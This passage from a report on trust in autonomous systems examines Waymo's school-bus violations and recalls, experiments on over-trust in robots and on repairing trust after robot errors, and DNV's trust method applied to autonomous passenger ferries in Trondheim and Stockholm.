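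### What Austin asked for

Waymo wrote to the school district on 5 November to reassure it that certain software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They reported an average of 1.5 violations a week, with five since Waymo's letter. In one of these, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law".

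The district took the five violations as proof that the updates were not working, and Waymo's reassurance seemed false within days. But all five happened by 14 November, while Waymo was still sending out the correction, so the cars involved may have been running the old software. If Waymo had told the district on 5 November that the rollout would take until the 17th, the district could have judged the fix from that date.

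Better evidence came on 1 December, after every car had received the update. A Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating during school hours. The company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined", the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall on 5 December but still refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo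 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) notes that school officials in Atlanta made a similar request. The Austin district repeated its request in January, when it had counted 24 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

A reasonable argument for refusing is that many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled in cars with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. But the argument works only if a Waymo car is less likely than a human driver to pass any given stopped bus, and Waymo did not include that comparison in its recall report. The district also wanted a guarantee of compliance, which a lower rate than human drivers would not have provided.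 A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off streets with bus stops while children were waiting, might have given the district most of what it wanted with less disruption to Waymo's service.

### What a software recall does

A software recall can be mostly paperwork, whereas a recall for a faulty part usually means that owners take their cars to a garage. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles it recalled and had updated all of them by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the report on 10 December, so the recall itself changed nothing in the cars.

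Waymo publicly and formally acknowledged a safety defect, named a cause and described a remedy, which gave NHTSA something definite to check. It also listed the dates when it learned of the problem and acted, and stated that no collisions had resulted. This was much more open than Cruise's first written report, which left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The word "recall" seems to have misled people. Waymo had made one fix, the November software update, and the December recall was a report about it. But in its January statement, the Austin district complained of violations "even after the November software update and December software recall", as though Waymo had tried twice to fix the problem.

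NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026), or nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA says it has identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of which happened after 17 November 2025. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and investigate what caused the later incidents.

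Opening a query does not mean the agency has found the fix inadequate. The agency may decide it is satisfied with the fix, or it may press for a new or wider recall. The query does not cover whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, or whether they should run during school hours.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on an AI news site.

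### Judging whether the fix worked

Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, that would not show that the fix failed, because the period before it was short. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before every car had the correction, and nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query. Waymo's fleet also grew during that year. In the following invented example, the same count fits both a fix that worked and one that did not.

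| | Before the fix | After: cars meet buses as often | After: cars mostly avoid buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 36 | 36 |
| Cars | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Stopped buses each car meets per week | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total encounters | 18,000 | 108,000 | 27,000 |
| Incidents | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| **Incidents per 1,000 encounters** | **1.0** | **0.33** | **1.33** |

In both versions, 36 of the 54 incidents happened after the fix. If the cars met buses as often as before, the incident rate fell by two-thirds. If Waymo had started routing them away from schools, a car that did meet a bus was a third more likely to pass it than before. Miles driven would help distinguish the two cases, but encounters with stopped buses are the better measure because a car can drive many miles without meeting one.

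In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the right figure, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The agency's public summary of the query does not give the answer. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA also marked the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether "a majority" means 51 per cent or 95. The public figures are the numbers of vehicles, Waymo's 12 citations, its mileage (about two million miles a week in October 2025), and the school districts' counts (24 in Austin by mid-January and at least six in Atlanta).

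Austin's school district counted 19 violations in the 12 weeks up to 14 November and about five in the next two months. Excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, those two months had roughly six school weeks, and the earlier rate would have produced about nine violations. Even if the rate had not changed, chance would produce five or fewer about one time in nine. On this evidence, the update may have helped, but it did not solve the problem.

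Waymo's claim about citations is stronger evidence of improvement than it may look. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November, and at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations. A count of zero can't be luck, but it could reflect a change in how the district reviews its footage or issues citations. Cars can also pass buses that have no camera. But if the district's checks stayed the same, the cars were committing far fewer violations by the spring.

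That would not show that the November update was adequate. Waymo's wording suggests that it was still receiving citations until about March, so later changes may explain the improvement. Waymo could be right that it has largely solved the problem even if NHTSA finds that the remedy in the recall report was insufficient.

The agency could settle much of this with a monthly table of encounters and incidents, broken down by software version and cause. An incident caused by a remote agent's wrong answer should count against the service as a whole, but not against a software change that dealt with something else. Before releasing a fix, a team in Waymo's position could prepare such a table and decide how many further incidents would lead it to restrict the cars. It could also share the table with the school district, which otherwise sees the violations but not the times the cars stopped correctly.

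### The construction-zone recall

Waymo responded differently when its cars had trouble on freeways. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of them drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The next day Waymo imposed restrictions again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

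Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars had sometimes failed to recognise the construction zones and sometimes given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company sent out new software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

As with the school buses, Waymo's first measures dealt with the causes it knew about, and incidents with a partly different cause followed. But on the freeways Waymo stopped the risky activity while it investigated, which it had refused to do during school hours. Disruption to service may explain some of the difference, since a taxi can usually reach its destination by other streets, whereas the Austin district wanted the cars off the road for about eight hours a day. Still, a parent could reasonably ask why Waymo paused for lane closures but not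 for children getting off a bus.

Waymo had more trouble on freeways after the June recall. On 18 November 2026, it suspended freeway rides in every city after two traffic incidents led California regulators to intervene (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). The new incidents may have been unrelated to construction zones.

### A good crash record and a visible fault

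Waymo publishes comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026), an article from the public radio station LAist, describes Waymo's safety record as improving, with caveats. The cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by July 2025. That distance is still short for judging deaths, because the US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven.

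A crash rate also leaves out everything that does not end in a crash, so all 19 of Austin's violations could have happened without changing it. Waymo noted in its recall report that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past the buses, so its cars may well be less dangerous than a distracted driver doing the same. But the sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind a bus until the child steps out. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) opened a separate inquiry and records that, according to Waymo, the child had minor injuries.

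The two kinds of evidence are also useful to different people. A low crash rate is a good reason for someone to trust a Waymo with a trip across town, but a parent at a bus stop wants to know whether the next car will stop. Trust that is specific in Lee and See's sense would be high for the trip and lower for the bus stop, at least until the company showed that the cars had improved there. A parent can therefore accept the crash statistics and still worry about the buses.

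Repeated violations also raise doubts about the company. When a human driver passes a stopped school bus, parents learn little about other drivers. Waymo's cars share their software, so one video suggests what thousands of cars might do. Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within days, which should make its cars easier to trust after a fault than a city's human drivers. But once Waymo has said that the correction is in place, each new video gives people reason to doubt its statements as well as its software. Mayer and colleagues would treat this mismatch between words and actions as evidence about the company's integrity, which a better crash rate does not address.

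Public opinion seems to include both reactions. In a Texas poll reported in *Poll* (Ardary, 2026), people supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies running them. The poll dates from June, after months of local news about the buses, but we cannot tell from it whether the buses caused the demand for tougher rules. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same questions before and after such incidents, or compare people who had heard of them with people who had not. Separate questions about riding in the cars and about meeting them near a school would also help.

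## Experiments on excessive trust and on repairing trust after errors

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees a machine fail and how it responds, so they can compare groups that differ in little else. This helps them measure how much distrust one kind of incident causes, which is hard to do with a poll. Two well-known experiments seem to contradict each other. In the first, people followed a robot during a fire alarm minutes after watching it lose its way. In the second, none of the repair strategies tested fully restored people's opinion of a robot after it made three mistakes.

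### The emergency guide robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency if it had just guided them badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then completed a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For half the people in the main experiment, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

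The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs, was in another direction.

All 26 participants in the published result followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go wrong. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reports that 30 people took part, but the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and two more stayed in the conference room. Counting the two who stayed, 26 of 28 followed the robot.

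The groups were also small. Even if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot, the true rate could be as low as about 80 per cent. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the result cannot show whether the bad guidance lowered trust, only that any drop was too small to change what people did.

The remaining volunteers, about a dozen, took part in variants of the experiment. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. They still followed it when the alarm went off. In another variant, the robot pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Some people obeyed, and most did not take the safe way out, although that majority would also include anyone who hesitated beside the robot.

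The researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or make clear when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The breakdown variant suggests that announcing a malfunction earlier may not make it clear enough. Participants did question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency, so a warning probably has to reach people while they are deciding where to go. For example, a robot that has lost its position could switch off its lights and lower its arms, leaving people to look for the exit signs.

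### Why people followed it

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thinks people believe that such robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes. This over-trust doesn't quite explain the behaviour of the 13 people who had just seen the robot make a mistake. They may have thought that finding a meeting room and leading an evacuation were separate functions, and the label on the robot's side would have encouraged that belief.

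The researchers also suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. Some of that authority may have belonged to the experimenters, who had asked the participants to follow the robot as part of a study. Participants could reasonably assume that somebody responsible had put it in the hallway, so some may have trusted the university more than the robot, or simply done as they were asked. Others may have guessed that the fire was staged, in which case they risked nothing by following.

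It is also possible that following the robot was their best option, since the hallway they had entered by was full of smoke. Under the rule for reliance given earlier, a person compares the robot's likely errors with their own. Someone who thinks the robot has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong should still follow it if they think the smoky route has a 50 per cent chance of being blocked and either mistake would be equally dangerous. This explanation is weaker for the dark room, which was not a promising alternative to the smoke.

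Studies in virtual settings had given the opposite result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants navigated a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot's guidance. Georgia Tech notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people more willing to hand over responsibility. A lack of better options in a realistic emergency would also explain the difference, because in a virtual maze a wrong turn does no harm and exploring alone is a good alternative.

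An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing the robot with a plain arrow for some participants and keeping the familiar hallway clear of smoke for others. If as many people followed the arrow as followed the robot, the robot would matter little. If people walked back through the clear hallway, the smoke would explain much of the original result.

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot-guided evacuation* (2023) reports a larger experiment, with 112 people, in which researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning and about 95 per cent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. A distant exit may be safe, so following the robot there is not necessarily over-trust. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) cites another group's evacuation test in which a robot persuaded only about 12 per cent of evacuees.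 Wagner warns that laboratory results may not hold in a real emergency, when people are frightened and may react without considering how well the robot performs.

### Three wrong boxes

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, asked whether a robot could regain trust after repeated errors. The study had 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan's press release *Robot* (2023). Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes the task, set in a simulated warehouse on a computer screen. The participant and a robot must put ten boxes on a conveyor belt. The robot picks up and presents each box, and the participant checks whether its serial number matches the one on a display. The team gains a point for a correct box and loses one for an incorrect box. The robot violates trust by presenting the wrong box, which wastes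 time, and participants can see the clock and the score.

The robot made three such errors and tried to repair trust with one of four strategies. The wording below is invented, and the last column gives the mechanism that Esterwood and Robert proposed.

| Strategy | Example | How it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I picked the wrong box." | The person forgives the robot |
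| Denial | "I picked the right box. The display was wrong." | The person blames something else, usually because of false information |
| Explanation | "I misread a smudged serial number." | The person understands what happened |
| Promise | "I'll pick the right box next time." | The person thinks about future performance and forgets the error |

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on nine questionnaire items covering ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model. After three errors, no repair strategy had fully restored perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were consistently the least effective.

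The participants answered these questions only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show whether an apology worked after the first error and then wore off, or never worked much. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), which reports a companion experiment with 100 participants, measured trust after each error. The repairs made a significant difference only after the second error. People's general attitude to robots changed the effect of promises but not of the other strategies.

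A robot that gets about three boxes in ten wrong is not very able, and participants who marked it down were right. If an apology had fully restored their opinion of its ability, they would have been over-trusting it. The press release treats the failure to restore trustworthiness as a problem because people may work around a robot that has since improved. That danger is real, and the port's drivers did the same with their tractor. The experiment would be more informative about repair if the robot stopped making errors for some participants, so that researchers could see whether their ratings rose with its performance.

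### Small effects from words

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by the same two researchers, which pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each repair strategy with offering no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful". A small average effect can still include cases in which repair works well or backfires, and other studies suggest when this happens.

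The effect of an explanation seems to depend on the cause of the failure. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), an explanation restored the partner's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity after an error, but only its perceived ability after a deliberate choice. Learning that a machine did something on purpose may help people understand it but also make them like it less.

Apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring a robot's perceived ability and integrity as errors accumulate, according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments. Trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler repair. Denials also work poorly after repeated errors, and in some conditions they are worse than silence. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denials cause more discomfort than an apology or compensation.

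Actions look more promising than words for repairing trust after a robot's errors. An online experiment, *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), found compensation the most effective repair for a robot that repeatedly let its partner down, raising both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) also recommends adding corrective action to a robot's apologies. It suggests that after repeated errors a robot should switch automatically to a mode in which a person confirms its work, or show evidence such as a photograph of the workspace. Having a person confirm the work would be useful even if it did nothing for trust, because it would catch some of the next errors.

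### Recovered ratings, reduced reliance

In the same study, people felt much better about communicating with the robot after it apologised, but their view of its competence recovered only partly. Their willingness to reallocate work to it dropped after as few as two errors. An implementation team that asked users only whether the robot was pleasant to deal with would conclude that the apology had worked, even though users were giving the robot less work.

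In Guo's (2026) *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, participants built block structures with guidance from either a humanlike robot or a person secretly working with the researcher. After a correct round, the guide made a mistake, then apologised, explained it and promised to do better. Overall trust in the robot returned to its starting level, and willingness to rely on it seemed to as well. But the gap between willingness to rely on the robot and on the person widened again in the last round. So people may trust a robot as much as they did before its mistake and still prefer to rely on a human colleague.

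Guo found that trust fell further after a human's mistake than after a robot's, and that only trust in the robot fully recovered. Researchers often expect the larger fall to follow the robot's error, because people assume that machines are nearly perfect. One likely reason for the result is that participants trusted the person more at the start, so they had more trust to lose. The robot's full recovery also looks less impressive because trust in it only had to return to a lower level.

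Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, compared human and robot partners in a game played for real money. The participant acted as a banker and lent a runner between $1 and $13 each round. The runner collected boxes in a virtual maze and decided how much to pay back. In the third and fourth of five rounds, the runner let the banker down by running badly, breaking a promise about the payment, or collecting boxes that paid only the runner. The banker lost the same amount in each case, so only the reason for the loss differed.

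Participants' ratings fell by similar amounts whether the runner was a person or a robot, but over time participants took more risk with the robot. The 44 participants were divided among two kinds of partner and three kinds of violation, so each group had only about seven people, too few to rule out quite large differences in the ratings. *Trust violations due to error or choice* also found no difference between human and robot partners. On this evidence, a team should not assume that users will forgive its system less readily than they would a colleague.

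### Why measures of trust disagree

Participants in a study by Alarcon and colleagues rated human and robot partners similarly but lent them different amounts. In a small study, *The Robot That Showed Remorse*, a robot misheard people and then apologised with a show of remorse, apologised without one, or did not apologise. The robot's response had a barely significant effect on people's behaviour but none on their stated beliefs.

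Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire, on which people rate statements such as "The runner really looks out for what is important to me". A good questionnaire measures perceived ability separately from perceived integrity and benevolence, which shows what kind of repair to attempt. Results are hard to compare across studies when researchers write their own questions. Of the 34 articles that de Souza and colleagues reviewed, only seven used a validated scale alone, and eight combined several measures.

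Researchers can also measure reliance, for example by recording how much money people lend or whether they follow a robot. But reliance has causes other than trust, and it can stay the same even when trust changes a lot. Suppose a person's trust in a guide robot falls from 80 to 60 on a 100-point scale. If they need a trust level above 70 to use the robot in calm conditions, they will stop using it. If the smoke leaves them so few options that 40 is enough, they will follow it. A questionnaire would record the same fall in both cases, but the person's behaviour would suggest that trust had collapsed in the first and not changed in the second. This may partly explain the difference between the fire experiment and the virtual ones.

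Physiological measures such as heart rate, sweating and eye movements can track a person's reactions from moment to moment without interrupting the task. But a raised heart rate in a smoky hallway might come from distrust of the robot, fear of the fire or walking quickly. Eye movements are easier to interpret, because someone who keeps checking a machine is probably unsure of it, though they may only be curious.

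The measures also capture different stages of trust. Mehrotra and colleagues sort concepts of appropriate trust into beliefs, intentions and actions, and a repair can affect one without the others. Differences between the measures are therefore often useful. If ratings recover but use does not, the team should look for a practical obstacle or a fear that the questionnaire missed. If people keep using the system while their ratings fall, they may have no alternative.

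For a system in service, usage logs and a very short questionnaire are the most practical combination. The logs should record when people switch the system off, take over from it or redo its work. The questionnaire could ask, for example, "Of the next 100 deliveries to this ward, how many do you expect to go wrong?" The team needs to give it before launch and at regular intervals afterwards, because once a failure has happened they can no longer find out what people expected before it. Physiological sensors are rarely worth using, because they are intrusive, staff may reasonably see them as surveillance, and the team would still need to interview people to explain the readings.

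### From minutes to months

Short experiments are a good way to compare messages a robot might give after an error. Researchers can make the same robot commit the same error and randomly assign participants to hear an apology or a denial. A hospital or taxi company can seldom do this. If denials restore less trust than apologies, the difference very likely comes from the message. A team can use such experiments to rule out poor messages before trying them on real users.

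The results are much weaker evidence about lasting trust. In the warehouse simulation, errors occur after a few boxes. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day and fails once in 100 would fail every other day, with 99 successes between failures. Those successes might restore trust without any message, or ward staff might come to see the robot as unreliable. Real users also talk to each other, learn which tasks to avoid and sometimes lose money or time that matters to them.

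There is little evidence from longer use. *Understanding the effects of robots' errors on people's trust in HRI* drew on 154 people who went through an interactive story, but only six who met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) is based on observations of people using a coffee robot outside the laboratory. About 71 per cent of those who came back stopped filming it, and 43 per cent tended to walk away or look at their phones while it worked. These percentages could come from a group as small as seven people, so they are only suggestive.

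Some of the coffee robot's users also remembered exactly where it had failed. After seeing it fail to pick up a coffee capsule, they reacted at that same step on a later visit, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time". This suggests that after fixing a fault, a team can try to repair trust by letting users watch the step that used to fail, instead of asking them to accept a general assurance. This option tends to be overlooked in experiments with short tasks.

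New research still relies heavily on brief tasks. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test whether jokes help a robot regain trust after minor errors but not after serious ones. Participants will do an online task in the same simulated warehouse and report whether they would use the robot again. These stated intentions are useful evidence, but the researchers will not observe whether participants actually use it again.

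None of these experiments involved regulators. Participants judged a robot they had just watched, whereas officials work mostly from documents and can demand more of them. Officials may also treat a recall as a repair and check whether it worked, as NHTSA is doing with Waymo's. The most relevant experimental result is probably the one about errors and choices. If it applied to organisations, a company could restore confidence in its engineering by explaining a technical fault, but a similar explanation would not settle doubts about a decision to withhold information. That would fit California's demand that Cruise account separately for its technology and its disclosures. This is a guess, because students' reactions to a robot partner are weak evidence about how a government agency would react.

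### When repair is legitimate

A repair message can restore unwarranted trust in a system. Researchers usually count a repair as successful when trust rises, without asking whether it should. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a simulated emergency in which a robot that had made a mistake tried to repair people's trust. More people followed the robot when it did this during the emergency than when it did so just after the mistake. The timing made the message more persuasive but did not improve the robot's ability to find exits, and in a real evacuation, misplaced trust could be fatal.

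The same paper cites a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors and the least effective admitted a problem of integrity. A team that chooses explanations by their effect on trust may therefore be tempted to mislead people by blaming external factors for errors that had other causes.

One script in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) shows how easily a reassuring message goes too far. After a wrong delivery, the robot explains that a smudge on its cameras confused it, that a staff member has cleaned the lens, and that "this won't happen again". In service, this would be acceptable only if a smudge really had caused the error and someone had cleaned the lens. Even then, the last part promises too much, because lenses get dirty again. "Staff now check the lens every morning" would be less comforting but would give users something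 they could verify.

Trust repair is legitimate when it is honest and brings people's trust closer to the level that the system's performance and the team's conduct justify. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 8 per cent of its trips, but after a bad week nurses expect it to fail on 10 per cent. An apology that lowers their estimate to 4 per cent does harm if the robot is unchanged, because they will stop checking deliveries that still need checking. If engineers have cut the failure rate to 3 per cent and can show the record, the same change in the nurses' estimate is an improvement. Saying nothing would then be a mistake, because the nurses would keep doing work that the robot could safely do for them.

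A team can apologise before it has a fix, as long as it does not encourage people to rely on the system again. It might tell the nurses that it is sorry about the lost deliveries and has not yet found the cause, and that they should carry urgent medicines themselves until it does. That message could raise the nurses' trust in the team while rightly keeping their trust in the robot low.

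## Methods proposed for implementation teams, applied to an autonomous ferry

The implementation teams in the earlier cases mostly responded to trust problems as they arose. Researchers have also proposed general methods for finding such problems early. A small passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway, is a good case for comparing these methods, because one grew out of the ferry project and another research group has since rehearsed an emergency on a similar ferry in Stockholm.

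### A ferry instead of a bridge

*The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (Glomsrud and Bach, 2023) traces the ferry to opposition to bridges. A professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) objected to a planned footbridge because it would block the vintage boats that use Trondheim's canal. Residents were also resisting the city's plan for another bridge. A small electric ferry would let people cross without closing the canal to boats, and would be cheaper to run without a crew. Norwegian SciTech News' *NTNU trials world’s first urban autonomous passenger ferry* compares the ferry to the ferrymen who used to row people around the city.

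The university has led work on prototypes since 2016, and the start-up Zeabuz is developing the idea commercially. For three weeks in September and October 2022, the prototype milliAmpere2 carried members of the public across a 100-metre stretch of water. It made almost 500 trips and carried more than 1,500 passengers, according to *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024). A second public trial ran from 25 June to 24 August 2024, and *Questionnaire dataset about user experience of an autonomous ferry* contains answers from 146 participants.

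The MF Estelle, a commercial ferry with Zeabuz's software, now carries up to 24 passengers on a 700-metre canal route in Stockholm. An operator on board starts each crossing, and the ferry then raises its ramp, crosses and docks by itself. The plan is to remove the operator eventually. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the ferry still normally carried one operator and had no dedicated control centre on shore. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Frostabåten* describes a newer test boat on the fjord at Trondheim and a student project on how passengers respond when machines take over the crew's tasks.

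### What passengers worried about

Before the public trial, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, asked potential passengers about a ferry with no crew. Glomsrud and Bach, who both work for DNV, report that people were concerned about safety but also feared crime, violence and vandalism with nobody in authority on board. This fear is understandable, because the ferry carried about three people a trip on average in 2022 and a passenger could easily be alone with one stranger.

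The participants discussed cameras and a way to contact an operator on shore. Cameras would make the crossing more secure but less private. Live video that was not stored would let the operator respond to a fight and leave the company holding less personal data, but the police would have no recording afterwards. Participants also asked how the ferry would serve children, wheelchair users and people who are blind or deaf. They suggested floor markings, braille, and announcements that passengers could both hear and read.

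Passengers in the 2022 trial raised some of the same concerns and some new ones. *User Experience of Autonomous Ferries* (Petermann, Alsos and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 164 people who had just made the crossing. The main themes were the ferry's motion and docking, how hard it was to interpret its manoeuvres without a visible operator, how long people expected to wait for it, and how they got from the quay onto the ferry. Boarding is easy to overlook when designing the ferry itself, but an accessible deck doesn't help a wheelchair user who cannot get aboard.

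Passengers also became uncertain when the ferry stopped mid-crossing for no obvious reason, and they wanted to know what was happening throughout the trip. A stop may be safe, for instance if the ferry is giving way to another boat. In Lee and See's terms, these passengers lacked information about process (here, why the ferry had stopped), which a better safety record would not have provided.

Interviews held after a ride leave out everyone who refused to board. The trial also had safety operators, so passengers could only guess how they would feel without any. *A mixed-method approach for assessing passengers’ perspectives of autonomous urban ferries* proposes four sessions in which a broad range of public transport users discuss the idea, take a simulated trip in a full-scale mock-up, ride a real prototype and then discuss the idea again. A team could use the mock-up to simulate a crossing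 with no staff before offering a real one. People who would never ride the ferry could still usefully explain why in the first session.

### An emergency exercise in Stockholm

Costa and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that operates the Estelle, rehearsed an emergency in which nobody from the company was on board to help. A dummy fell into the water, a simulated battery fire sent artificial smoke onto the deck, and the operator then lost control of the ferry. Three members of the Stockholm fire department responded, and three researchers played the passengers.

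The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if crews were busy. Until then, passengers might have to throw the lifebuoy and keep pointing at the person in the water. The company and its passengers would therefore depend on each other, but the company cannot train passengers as it trains a crew. The responders missed having someone on board who knew the ship, and they doubted that everyone would want to operate an unfamiliar computer screen, even with instructions.

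The operator had to watch the ferry while dealing with the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, which he found to be "too many external links". The participants thought passengers would expect to speak to the operator directly. The operator suggested first playing passengers a recorded message saying that the company knew about the emergency and that help was on its way. This would give him time to think, but passengers would soon have questions that a recording could not answer.

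He felt calmer in the control room than as captain during drills on board, but he warned that remote work could feel like a video game. His control room was the ferry's own bridge with the windows covered, so he could presumably still feel the ferry move. An operator on shore would not feel a collision or a large wave and would have to notice it on a screen.

The exercise was a good way to find tasks that nobody would do on an uncrewed ferry, such as starting the fire suppression system, which currently can't be done remotely. The exercise took place in light winds, after everyone had been briefed, and it gives much less idea of how frightened passengers would behave.

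### DNV's Ecosystem of Trust

Glomsrud and Bach's method, the Ecosystem of Trust, treats the ferry, the people it affects, the rules it operates under and the waterway as interdependent parts of one system. The team starts during development by listing the people and organisations affected. It sorts them into three groups by how an accident would affect them, then records what each group needs to trust and what it could lose.

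| Group | Who belongs to it | What they need to trust | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand | Passengers, remote operators, people in other boats, swimmers | That the ferry is safe, secure, comfortable and better than the alternatives | Injury, death, distress, delays |
| Second-hand | Manufacturers, software developers, suppliers | That parts work as their makers claim and passengers use the ferry as intended | Legal liability and public responsibility |
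| Third-hand | Regulators, investors, insurers | That the rules are suitable, the financial forecasts are accurate and the builders and operators comply | Loss of money or reputation |

The table helps a team notice that trust runs in several directions. But Glomsrud and Bach describe the third group as people who invest in the ferry and expect it to succeed, which fits an investor better than a regulator, who has to be willing to refuse permission. None of the groups includes the rescue services, although the Stockholm exercise suggests that an uncrewed ferry would depend heavily on them. The categories are deliberately simplified, so a team should adapt them instead of just filling in the boxes.

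Next, the team traces ripple effects, the ways a change for one party affects the others. Suppose it installs cameras because passengers fear crime. The operator now has more screens to watch, a supplier must protect the video from hackers, and the company must comply with privacy law. If passengers learn about the cameras only after boarding, the cameras may create a new trust problem. Tracing these effects can also reveal people the team had forgotten, such as residents whose windows the cameras overlook.

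The team also looks for crucial moments, when passengers are especially likely to feel uncertain or worried, such as bad weather, a large wave or another ferry approaching. For each one, the team and the people concerned work out what the ferry should do and what passengers need to hear. For example, if another ferry approaches, the autonomous ferry might slow down or stop and tell passengers why.

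The team's work continues after launch, because people's habits and the surroundings change. An operator who has never seen the ferry fail may start to skip the boarding checklist. Glomsrud and Bach consider over-trust a bigger problem than under-trust, since teams already expect people to be wary of a new machine and prepare for that wariness. They call trust "correct" when people keep following the safety rules even when they trust the ferry. The operator should therefore complete the checklist even after a long run of crossings without problems. Whenever monitoring reveals a change, the team revisits its list of parties, needs and risks.

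### Whether assurance is the only proven way

Glomsrud and Bach argue that assurance, meaning evidence organised to give others justified confidence, is "the only proven and available way" to foster and maintain the correct level of trust. The 2023 paper declares no conflict of interest, although it discloses that DNV sells assurance and worked on the ferry.

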